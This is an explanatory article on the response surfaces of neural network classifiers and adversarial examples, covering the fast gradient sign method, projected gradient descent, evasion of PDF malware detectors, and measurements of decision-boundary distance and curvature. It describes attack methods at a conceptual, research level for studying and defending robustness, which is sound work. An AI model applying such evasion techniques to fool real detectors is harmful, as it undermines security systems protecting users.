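# The response surface of a neural network classifier and its vulnerability to runtime attacks

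## The response surface of a classifier and what a runtime attack does to an input

A neural network classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. It passes each input through layers of simple arithmetic governed by a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights from labelled examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network is a function that gives each input a score for every class. The response surface is this function pictured as a landscape, with the possible inputs as the ground and the network's confidence in an answer as the height.

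The shape of the response surface matters because a network that labels ordinary test images correctly can give a confident wrong answer after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers demonstrated this weakness in deep networks in 2013. In the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a network labels a photograph of a pig as an airliner once someone adds faint noise to it. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly on purpose so that the network misclassifies it. Making one amounts to finding a small change that moves the input from a high point on the surface to a low one.

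### Inputs as points, answers as heights

A digital image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, the field's usual test dataset, is a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers. An image from the larger ImageNet collection, at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, has 150,528. If each number is a coordinate, the image is a single point in a space of 3,072 or 150,528 dimensions, and a slightly different image is a nearby point.

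The last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, the logit. A formula named softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The probability for a class is the network's confidence in it. Where no class is named, "confidence" here means confidence in the correct one. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, so it is positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. Training minimizes the loss, which for most classifiers is minus the logarithm of the confidence. The loss falls as confidence rises, so peaks in the confidence surface are valleys in the loss surface.

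With two classes, the confidence depends only on the margin m, through p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and a margin of zero gives exactly 50%. With more classes, the margin alone no longer determines the confidence. If ten classes all tie, the margin is zero and each class has a confidence of 10%. Confidence above 50% in the correct class guarantees a right answer, but the answer can also be right when that confidence is below 50%.

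### A toy surface with two inputs

Nobody can picture 3,072 dimensions, so take a classifier with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two classes, and let the margin be

m = 4(x1² − x2²)

At the point (1, 0), the margin is 4 and the confidence is 98.2%. At (0, 1), the margin is −4, the confidence is 1.8%, and the classifier gives the wrong answer. At the origin, the classes tie at 50%.

The blog post *Response geometry explains adversarial robustness* compares reading this surface to reading a contour map. Height is constant along a contour line, the fastest way up crosses the contours at right angles, and closely spaced contours mean steep ground. The input gradient points in the direction of fastest rise, and its length gives the steepness. For the toy margin, the gradient is (8x1, −8x2). At (1, 0) it is (8, 0), so a small step outward along x1 raises the margin by about eight times the length of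 the step. The gradient describes only the local slope, so it cannot reveal a cliff just beyond a gentle rise.

The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from point to point. For the toy margin, its diagonal entries are 8 for x1 and −8 for x2 at every point, and its other entries are zero. For a CIFAR-10 image the table has more than 9 million entries, and for an ImageNet image more than 22 billion, so researchers mostly examine it in a few directions at a time.

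Where the gradient is zero, the Hessian usually determines the shape of the surface around the point. If the surface bends down in every direction, the point is a peak, with lower confidence all around it. If it bends up in every direction, the point is a basin. If it bends up in some directions and down in others, the point is a saddle, like a mountain pass. The origin of the toy surface is a saddle, since confidence rises away from it along x1 and falls away from it along x2. If the minus sign in the formula were a plus, the origin would be a basin.

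Some networks cannot have peaks, basins or saddles. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel et al., 2026) gives a theorem about networks whose layers never get wider from input to output. If the activation functions (the simple nonlinear step inside each layer) are smooth and strictly monotone, and the weight matrices have full rank, then each output has a nonzero gradient everywhere and therefore none of these features. One of the paper's example functions is the toy surface with its sign flipped and without the factor of 4, so such a network cannot reproduce the toy surface. Critical points, where the gradient is zero, become possible once a layer is wider than the input. Image classifiers do have such layers. For example, a common network for CIFAR-10 turns the 3,072 input numbers into 65,536 in its first layer.

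Many networks use the ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, as Mądry and colleagues point out, so its margin consists of tilted flat facets that meet at creases. The Hessian of the margin is zero inside each facet, and the slope changes only at the creases. Measuring the curvature of such a network therefore requires comparing slopes a finite distance apart.

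The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. On the toy surface it consists of the two diagonal lines x2 = x1 and x2 = −x1, which cross at the saddle.

### Why confidence can look flat where the margin is steep

The table gives the steepness of both surfaces at a few points of the toy example.

| Point | Margin | Confidence | Slope of the margin | Slope of the confidence |
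|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the saddle | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5), on the boundary | 0 | 50% | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| (1, 0) | 4 | 98.2% | 8 | 0.14 |
| (1.58, 0) | 10 | 99.995% | 12.6 | 0.0006 |

The last two columns move in opposite directions as the point moves away from the boundary because of softmax. For two classes, the slope of the confidence equals p(1 − p) times the slope of the margin. At the boundary, p is one half and the factor is 0.25, its maximum. At a margin of 10, p is 0.99995 and the factor is about 0.000045, some 5,500 times smaller. Moving 0.1 toward the boundary from the last point in the table lowers the margin from 10 to 8.8, but lowers the confidence only from 99.995% to 99.985%. A plot of confidence therefore looks flat near that point, even though the margin is steeper there than at the other three points.

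Since p(1 − p) is always positive, the gradients of the logit and the probability point the same way, though the probability's gradient is smaller, and the saddle and the boundary are in the same places on both surfaces. For more than two classes, the factor p(1 − p) becomes a matrix, which *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) writes as Diag(p) − pp^T. Raising the logit of class i increases that class's probability at the rate p_i(1 − p_i), and raising the logit of another class j decreases it at the rate p_i p_j. Once one class holds nearly all the probability, every entry in the matrix is close to zero.

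The loss also flattens, but only where the classifier is correct. *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) works through a ten-class case in which the nine wrong logits stay at 1 and the correct one rises. The loss falls from 2.30 at a margin of 0 to 0.79 at a margin of 2 and 0.05 at a margin of 5, after which it hardly changes. Plots of the loss around an image therefore had large blank areas, so the paper plots the margin instead. The margin plots also show where the answer changes, along the line where the margin is zero.

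Confidence is therefore a poor guide to safety. Replacing the 4 in the toy formula with 40 doesn't move the decision boundary, so (1, 0) is as close to it as before, but the confidence there rises from 98.2% to almost exactly 100%. The slope of the confidence at that point is now close to zero, so an attacker who relies on it gets almost no information. This is an instance of gradient masking, in which the local gradient is useless although misclassified inputs lie nearby.

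### The surface over inputs and the landscape over weights

In most writing on machine learning, "loss landscape" means the loss as a function of the weights, with the data fixed. Mądry and colleagues consider training and attacks together. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small on given examples, while an attack holds the weights fixed and changes the input to make the same loss large. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) uses the names "weight loss landscape" and "input loss landscape". The distinction matters because a network's loss can stay low over a wide range of weights around the trained ones and still rise sharply with a small change to the input.

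Yu and colleagues tried to show this directly. They took two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, both about 90% accurate on unaltered images. One had standard training, on unaltered images, and the other had adversarial training, on images attacked during training. Against an attacker who could shift each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, the standard network was 0.0% accurate and the other 44.71%. They then plotted each network's loss over its weights and over its inputs, each time on a plane defined by two directions from a starting point. Over the weights, the two networks looked alike, with broad flat valleys. Over the inputs, the standard network's images sat in a small, deep hollow, and the other network's images in a wide one. Such plots are still used. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) takes the gradient as one axis and a random direction as the other.

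That comparison covers only one pair of networks, judged by eye on flat slices through very high-dimensional spaces, and later work casts doubt on its finding about weights. According to *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, the earlier weight plots reused adversarial images built against the original weights, which understates the loss once the weights change. When the attack is recomputed at every step, a flatter weight landscape goes with a smaller gap between robustness on training images and robustness on new ones. The gap can be large (84% against 43% for one adversarially trained network). Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found the same correlation using flatness measures that ignore the scale of the weights. The weight landscape therefore does bear on robustness, mostly on how well it carries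 over from training images to new ones, but studying it does not replace examining the surface over inputs.

Opazo gives a small counterexample to a certificate, published earlier in 2026, that used flatness over the weights to infer how far an input could move before its loss rose by a given amount. The counterexample has three training examples, all with the input value 1, two labelled class 1 and one labelled class 0. A simple classifier minimizes its average loss by giving class 1 a confidence of two thirds. At that setting the average loss has zero slope over the weights because the three examples' gradients cancel, but each example's own loss still has a nonzero slope. Moving a class 1 example from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.0023, more than 210 times what the certificate allowed.

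The same paper gives a second reason for caution. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so adding the same vector to every row of the last layer's weights leaves the response surface unchanged. But the flatness score used in the certificate grows without limit as that vector gets larger. An attacker who can alter only the input faces the same problem whichever vector is added.

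### What a runtime attacker may change

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides attacks by the stage at which they happen. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with the training data or with the model's parameters during training. In an evasion attack, the attacker modifies inputs to a network that is already trained. Here, "runtime attack" means an evasion attack, which changes the input but leaves the response surface unchanged. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses "run-time" for an attack that rewrites weights in the memory of a running system. That attack falls outside the definition used here because it changes the response surface itself.

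*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) states the conditions for a successful attack in standard form. The attacker adds a change δ to the input x and succeeds if the highest-scoring class is no longer the correct one, the size of δ is at most ε, and every pixel value remains valid. On the response surface, this means the margin must fall below zero within distance ε of x. A targeted attack must also make one particular wrong class score highest.

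The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and it means nothing until one says how to measure size. Two measures, or norms, dominate:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. Every value may move by up to ε at once, so the permitted region is a box around the image.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The permitted region is a ball.

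The usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which is 8 steps on the brightness scale, or about 3% of the full range. Changing all 3,072 numbers in an image by the full budget moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. The same budget allows an ℓ2 distance of 12.2 on an ImageNet image. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025) treats an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, roughly 0.5, and an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255 as relatively mild.

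On the toy surface, the distance to the decision boundary depends on the measure. The boundary points nearest to (1, 0) are (0.5, 0.5) and its mirror image (0.5, −0.5), which are 0.71 away in ℓ2 and 0.5 away in ℓ∞. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6, the attacker can reach (0.4, 0.6), where the confidence is 31% and the answer is wrong. The gradient at (1, 0) has no x2 component, so an attacker who moves straight downhill heads for the saddle instead of either nearest point.

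These budgets serve more to measure robustness than to describe real attackers. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues for testing with small budgets because a classifier that fails such a test will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, although passing does not imply that it is safe from them.

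Attackers also differ in what they can see. With full (white-box) access, the attacker knows the weights and can compute the gradient exactly. With query-only (black-box) access, the attacker submits inputs and reads the replies. If the replies include confidence scores, the attacker can measure the height of the surface at nearby points and estimate the slope from the differences, though the flattening by softmax makes this harder. If the replies contain only the label, the attacker learns just which side of the boundary a point is on, but can still search along the boundary for the point closest to the original image. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent query-only attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Researchers still test defences mainly with full access because they want to know the worst case.

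The usual measure in such a test is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget. The 0.0% and 44.71% above are robust accuracies. One can estimate ordinary accuracy by sampling images and counting the mistakes, but no amount of random sampling inside the box reliably finds its worst point. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit that a better attack could lower.

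## The first explanations: isolated errors or a steady slope (2013 to 2016)

Two groups published gradient attacks on trained classifiers in 2013. One worked in computer security, where researchers had long studied how spammers disguise telltale words to get past filters, though only for linear classifiers and a few closely related types. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) extended this kind of evasion to any classifier whose score has a gradient.

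Their attack starts from a malicious sample and a score g(x) that is positive when the classifier calls the sample malicious. It takes a short step in the direction in which g falls fastest, then repeats. Whenever the total change exceeds a set limit, it moves the sample back to the limit. In outline, the method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which later became the standard attack.

Biggio and colleagues mainly tested their attack on a detector for malicious PDF files, which counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. They trained and tested it on 500 malicious and 500 harmless files. Deleting an object from a PDF can break it, but adding one is easy, so they allowed the attacker only to raise the counts. A linear support vector machine (a classifier that adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight) missed almost every malicious file after the attacker added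 5 to 10 keywords. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight. Attacks worked nearly as often when they were built on a substitute detector, trained on 100 files that the real one had labelled. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey, describes these as the first results to show that non-linear malware detectors can fail in this way.

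Neural networks at first looked much safer than support vector machines. For most files, the descent stopped after a few steps because the network's score was nearly flat far from the decision boundary (the flattening of confidence described in the previous section). Biggio and colleagues then added a second term to the attack, which pulled each file toward regions crowded with harmless files. This gave the descent a direction where the score was flat, and the networks failed far more often. The earliest apparent robustness of a neural network in this literature was therefore largely due to the attack's weakness.

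### The smallest change that works

The other group came from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, questioned an assumption that most people in the field made without stating it: a network that does well on new images must also be right in the immediate neighbourhood of an image it already labels correctly. They searched for the smallest change r that makes the network f give a chosen wrong label l:

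minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel value of x + r between 0 and 1

Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so they minimised c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) instead. The constant c sets the penalty for a larger change, and they tried different values until the network gave the label l. They used the L-BFGS optimiser, which uses a series of gradients to estimate the curvature as well as the slope.

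The search succeeded for every image and every network they studied. On AlexNet, a leading ImageNet network of the time, the average change was about 0.0065 of the brightness range, less than two steps out of 255, and the network classified all the altered images shown in the paper as "ostrich". On MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel grey images of handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole brightness range, left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

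More strangely, some images altered to fool one network also fooled another, an effect called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 images and trained a network of the same design on each. Images altered just enough to fool the first network fooled the second only 5.9% of the time, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, the figure rose to 43%, while noise of that size stayed at 2.7%. A minimal change moves an image only as far as the first network's decision boundary. The second network's boundary is probably in a slightly different place, so a larger change is more likely to cross both.

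The paper offered a guess at how a network could generalise well and still have errors next to practically every image. Adversarial examples might occupy low-probability "pockets" that random sampling almost never hits but that lie close to every input. Similarly, every real number has rational numbers close to it, but a real number picked at random is practically never rational. In this picture, the response surface is extremely uneven, with tiny regions of wrong answers scattered through it. The researchers said they did not deeply understand how often such errors occur.

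### The reply: the surface is too straight

A year later, two of the same researchers, Christian Szegedy and Ian Goodfellow, rejected the guess. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which they wrote with Shlens, argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. There was a clue in the 2013 results, where a classifier with no hidden layers, whose logits are tilted planes, was fooled by an average change of 0.062. Two networks with hidden layers needed 0.058 and 0.065. A tilted plane has no pockets, so pockets can't be necessary for the weakness.

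The argument needs only one sum. Take two classes and a linear margin, w·x + b, where w holds one weight per input. The attacker adds a change δ, each entry of which lies between −ε and ε. The margin moves by

w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

Each term can lower the margin by at most ε|wᵢ|, and does so when δᵢ = −ε sign(wᵢ). The largest total drop is therefore ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If the n weights have average absolute value a, the drop is εan. For a fixed a, it grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than ε. The attack succeeds exactly when the original margin is smaller than this drop.

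Suppose the average weight size is 0.01 and the budget is the usual 8/255. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, an aligned change moves the logit by about 0.96. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the terms cancel, and the typical shift is εa√n, about 0.017. With the 150,528 inputs of an ImageNet image, the two shifts are about 47 and 0.12. An aligned change is thus √n times as effective as a random one of the same size, or 55 times for the CIFAR-10 image and 388 times for the ImageNet image. This explains why the digits were still classified correctly under heavy noise but misclassified after a faint, deliberate change. It also explains why training on random noise helped so little in a control experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues. A network trained on digits with random noise of ±0.25 on each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with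 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

For a real network, w is replaced by the gradient. If the loss L is close to linear near x, the most damaging change within the ℓ∞ budget is

δ = ε sign(∇ₓL)

This is the fast gradient sign method, which needs one gradient calculation per image, where the 2013 attack needed a long search. On a linear two-class model, it finds the exact worst-case change within the limit ε. A logistic regression separating MNIST 3s from 7s had 1.6% error on the original images and 99% error after the step at ε = 0.25. That is a quarter of the brightness range, but people still read the digits easily because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank.

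On the full ten-digit task at the same ε, Goodfellow and colleagues reported these results:

| Classifier | Error on altered digits | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier, no hidden layers | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network, no hidden layers | 55.4% | 1.2% |

A maxout network is built from units that output the largest of several linear functions, so its surface consists of flat pieces. A radial basis function (RBF) network is strongly non-linear, with high confidence in a class only near a learned centre and lower confidence in every direction away from it. It also made many mistakes, but with almost no confidence. The researchers took this as support for their account. They could not turn it into a defence, though, because every model they tried with enough of this non-linearity to resist the attack performed badly on its training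 set.

A one-step attack relies on the linear approximation, so it can also fail where that approximation is poor, as it does on the toy surface from the previous section. From (1, 0) with ε = 0.6, the approximation gives a margin drop of 4.8, from 4 to −0.8, which would be a wrong answer. The step actually lands on (0.4, 0), where the margin is 0.64 and the answer is still right, and it misses the wrong answer at (0.4, 0.6).

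### What the linear account explains about transfer

If a surface falls steadily in some direction, every change with a large enough component along that direction is adversarial. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this by moving an image of a digit along the gradient sign direction and recording all ten logits of a maxout network. The logits changed in clearly straight segments, and the network misclassified the digit over long unbroken stretches of the line. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements in many dimensions that also contradict the idea of isolated errors.

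Broad regions make transfer much less surprising. A change built on one network works on another if their gradients are roughly similar, which is plausible when both learn the same task from similar data. The 2014 paper also proposed that all such networks resemble the linear classifier trained on the same training set. It tested this with adversarial digits built for the maxout network. When the linear softmax classifier also got one of these digits wrong, it gave the same wrong answer as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the RBF network. The paper concluded that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer but doesn't explain all of it.

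Averaging over several networks did not help much either. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of adversarial examples when the attack targeted all twelve, and 87.9% when it targeted only one. If each network had its own scattered errors, averaging should have removed most of them.

### Does the slope grow with the size of the image?

The figure of 47 for an ImageNet image is too high, because the calculation keeps the weight size at 0.01 while the number of inputs grows 49-fold. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, first circulated in 2018, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) pointed out that weights are smaller in units with more inputs. Before training, programmers set the weights of a unit with d inputs at random, with a typical size proportional to 1/√d, to keep signals from growing or shrinking too much from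 layer to layer. The aligned shift therefore grows with √d, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth with d. In the example, the ImageNet weights are one seventh the size, about 0.0014. The aligned shift is then about 6.7, seven times that of the small image, and the random shift stays at 0.017.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues restated the attack for any norm. To a first approximation, the loss rises by ε times the size of the input gradient, measured in the norm dual to the attacker's. For an ℓ∞ attacker, that size is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which gives the ε‖w‖₁ above. For an ℓ2 attacker, it is the gradient's ordinary length. They also proved that at initialisation this rise in loss grows as √d for fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, almost regardless of design. The proof does not cover networks with residual connections (shortcuts that carry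 a layer's input past it), and its assumptions about random weights stop holding once training begins.

The evidence for trained networks is experimental. The researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying each pixel, which adds inputs but no information, and trained similar convolutional networks on each size. The sum of the gradient's absolute values still grew in proportion to √d, and so did the damage from attacks. Accuracy on unaltered images didn't depend on image size. This is decent evidence that the trend came from the networks and not the images. The trend weakened as the researchers trained the networks harder against attacks, and it disappeared at about the point where accuracy began to fall.

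In a second experiment, on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, they trained many networks by several methods and compared the average gradient size with the share of images whose label an attack could change. The points fell close to a single curve whatever the training method, so the slope at the image predicted most of the vulnerability. However, the attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range in this experiment and 0.08% in the one with enlarged images, compared with about 3% for the usual budget of 8/255. A linear approximation is most accurate over such short distances, so these results are weaker evidence about larger attacks.

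Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, repeated the comparison on 192 trained networks, using real photographs and AI-generated pictures shrunk to between 64 and 400 pixels a side. They measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Exact √d growth would make that figure 39 times smaller at 400 pixels than at 64. For the most robust network at each size, it fell by a factor of about 6 on one dataset and more than 20 on another. The figure fell as the theory predicts, but more slowly. This fits the finding that training against attacks weakens the trend, since nearly all of these networks were trained that way. They leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the data or the design of the networks.

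### How straight the surface has to be

The response surface of a ReLU network is made of flat facets, so one can count how many lie between an image and its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found many facets, and more of them along the fast gradient sign direction than along random ones. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

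That is too strong, I think one can fairly say, if the creases are shallow.

The linear explanation requires only that the slope change little over the length of the attack, which is possible even if the surface has hundreds of slight creases along the way. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved that in networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers, the gradient hardly changes relative to its own size within a fairly large ball around a typical input. A step along the gradient flips the sign of the output, and the step's length, as a fraction of the input's, shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the input dimension.

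The theorem extended earlier results, including Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri's *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021). It does not hold for random networks whose depth grows fast enough with the input size, because they compute an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. A gradient step may work even without near-linearity. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, showed that it works on random networks of any width without proving that the function is close to linear.

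### Why training chooses such weights

The sum ε‖w‖₁ cannot fully explain the vulnerability because, as with the toy formula, scaling up the whole margin makes this sum larger without moving the decision boundary. The ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is the margin divided by ‖w‖₁. Small differences between real images also add up across many inputs, just as an attacker's changes do. Suppose a picture of a cat and a picture of a ship differ by 0.2 in each of their 3,072 values, and the signs of the weights match those differences. The two margins then differ by 0.2‖w‖₁, and if the boundary is halfway between them, an attacker needs ε = 0.1, about three times the usual budget. High dimension alone therefore does not make a linear classifier fragile. A full explanation must also show why training produces weights that line up so poorly with the differences between real images.

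Goodfellow and colleagues gave a partial explanation. Ordinary training rewards correct labels on the training images but not resistance to altered ones, and designers favour nearly linear units because they are easy to train. Unlike a purely linear model, a network with a hidden layer could in principle represent a resistant function, which stays constant around each training image and changes in between. Standard training does not steer the weights toward such a function. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed that, as training went on, the input gradients shrank on the training images and grew on the test images, and that the last few points of test accuracy came with a large loss of robustness.

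Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin argued in 2016 that linearity was not a sufficient explanation. According to the summary in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), they proposed instead that the boundary tilts so that it passes close to the data along directions in which natural images hardly vary. Gorton and Lewis (2025) wrote in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that there was still no consensus on the mechanism. They proposed that a major cause is superposition, in which networks pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions.

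## Measuring the decision boundary around an input, from 2016 to 2026

Researchers explained adversarial examples in 2013 by guessing that scattered pockets of error surround an image, and in 2014 by guessing that the classifier's output changes at a steady rate as the image changes. From 2016, researchers measured how far the decision boundary is from an image in different directions and how much it bends.

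### Distance to the boundary in a random direction

Suppose the boundary is a flat wall at distance r from the image. An attacker who can move in any direction heads straight for it. Now restrict the attacker to combinations of m fixed patterns, which form an m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. The best remaining path meets the wall at an angle and is therefore longer. Picture the straight-ahead direction as an arrow of length 1. The new path is longer than r by a factor of one over the length of the arrow's shadow on the subspace. A random subspace catches about m/d of the arrow's squared length, so the shadow is about √(m/d) long, and the distance within the subspace is about

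r√(d/m)

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved this rule for flat boundaries and extended it to gently curved ones. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, an attacker restricted to m = 100 random patterns needs a change √30.72, or about 5.5, times as large as an unrestricted attacker does. If the nearest boundary point is 0.2 away, the restricted attacker needs a change of about 1.1. With a single random direction the factor is about 55, which matches the advantage of aligned changes over random ones in the linear explanation. An attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions needs a change only 10 times as large, whatever the size of the image.

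The proof for curved boundaries holds only if they bend gently enough. Fawzi and colleagues measured bending at each point by the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays entirely on one side of it. This ball can be any size if the boundary is flat, and it shrinks as the boundary bends more sharply. The proof requires even the smallest of these balls to have a radius of at least about 5d/m times r, which in the example is more than 150 times the distance to the boundary.

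That radius is hard to compute for a real network, so the researchers tested the rule's prediction instead. For each of four networks, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they took 1,000 images and searched for the smallest change that altered the network's label, within random subspaces holding between a quarter and a hundredth of the input's dimensions. On average, the measured distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one. This strongly supports the rule, but only indirectly supports the flatness behind it. The direct evidence for flatness was a few two-dimensional slices, in which the boundary looked flat except where the boundaries of two different classes met. The patterns that make up the change need not be random. In one demonstration, the researchers combined shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" into a change too faint to see, and the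 network labelled the altered image a pineapple.

*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) restates the rule in terms of the gradient. A subspace perpendicular to the gradient is useless to an attacker. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−t²d/2), a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input space overlaps the gradient direction by at least √(k/d) − t. For a random subspace spanned by 100 patterns on a CIFAR-10 image, the typical overlap is 0.18, and the chance that it falls below 0.13 is at most about 4%.

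### Why noise tests miss a nearby boundary

An obvious way to test a classifier is to add random noise to its inputs and see whether the answers change. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved how badly this can fail. If a flat boundary lies at distance ε from an image, and the tester picks a point at random from the ball of radius δ around the image, the chance of landing on the wrong side is at most

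½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

where n is the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image and noise up to five times the distance to the boundary, the bound is about 3 in 10²⁸. At ten times the distance it is one in ten million. A tester could add noise for years and never see a mistake that an attacker finds with one gradient.

The experimental results agree in direction. Sutton and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into two-class problems, trained a network on each, and looked for the smallest step along the gradient that changed the network's answer. For every image on which this attack succeeded, they then tried 2,000 random changes and counted a failure if any of them changed the answer. They repeated the test with two pretrained ImageNet networks.

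| Test images | CIFAR-10 pairs (median) | ImageNet, ResNet50 | ImageNet, VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled by the gradient attack | 89.96% | 94.2% | 97.07% |
| Of these, fooled by noise up to 2 times as large | 0.17% | not tested | not tested |
| Up to 5 times as large | 2.57% | not tested | not tested |
| Up to 10 times as large | 40.57% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

The 40.57% is far above the roughly 0.02% that the theorem allows for 2,000 tries. This is probably because the attack followed a single direction, so its step was only an upper limit on the true distance, and ten times the step was often much more than ten times that distance. Bends in the boundary could also have contributed. The drop to 2.5% and 1.4% on the much larger ImageNet images is expected from the theorem.

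High dimension hides the weakness from random noise only if there is also a gap between the classes. Sutton and colleagues showed this with two classes that fill half-balls with their flat faces toward each other and the decision boundary midway between the faces. When the faces touch, the chance that noise changes an answer stays roughly constant as the dimension n grows. Most of a half-ball's volume lies within about 1/√n of its flat face, and noise of length δ moves a point toward the face by only about δ/√n, so the distance and the typical shift shrink together. When there is a gap, every point keeps a minimum distance from the boundary while the shift keeps shrinking, so noise almost never moves a point across. A classifier with a small but definite gap around its data will therefore look stable in a noise test and still be easy to attack.

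Training CIFAR-10 networks on images with large random noise also left them about as easy to attack and considerably less accurate, much as in the control experiment of 2014.

### Connected regions and a few bent directions

The pocket theory predicts islands, which are small regions where the network gives a wrong label, cut off from the main region for that label. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, looked for them in CaffeNet, an ImageNet network. They took two points with the same label and checked whether the straight line between them stayed inside the region for that label. If it didn't, they moved its midpoint to the nearest point inside the region and repeated the procedure on the two halves.

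They did this for 1,000 pairs in each of three settings: two real images, a real image and an attacked image from another class, and a real image and an attacked image of pure noise. They found a path for every pair. So an attacked image that the network classifies as a puma is connected to real images of pumas by a path along which the label never changes.

The regions have complex shapes. A random blend of two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, but a blend of five or more usually lost it. Connectedness is a weak property, since two large areas joined by a thin corridor count as one region. The method also checks only sample points along each path. The result rules out separate regions for the pairs tested in one network, but it does not measure how wide the regions are.

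In the same work, Fawzi and colleagues measured the boundary's bending directly. How much a curved surface bends at a point depends on the direction. The principal curvatures are the amounts of bending in a set of perpendicular directions, chosen one at a time so that each bends the most among those left. By the usual convention, a positive value means that the boundary bends in around the image, and a negative one means that it bends away. They computed these curvatures for two CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and NiN, at the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 images. The great majority were close to zero, and more of the few large ones were negative than positive.

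The boundary was strongly bent along largely the same directions from image to image. The researchers extracted 200 of these directions from 100 training images, and the boundary was also strongly bent along them near images they had not used. Noise confined to these 200 directions changed many more labels than noise confined to the remaining directions.

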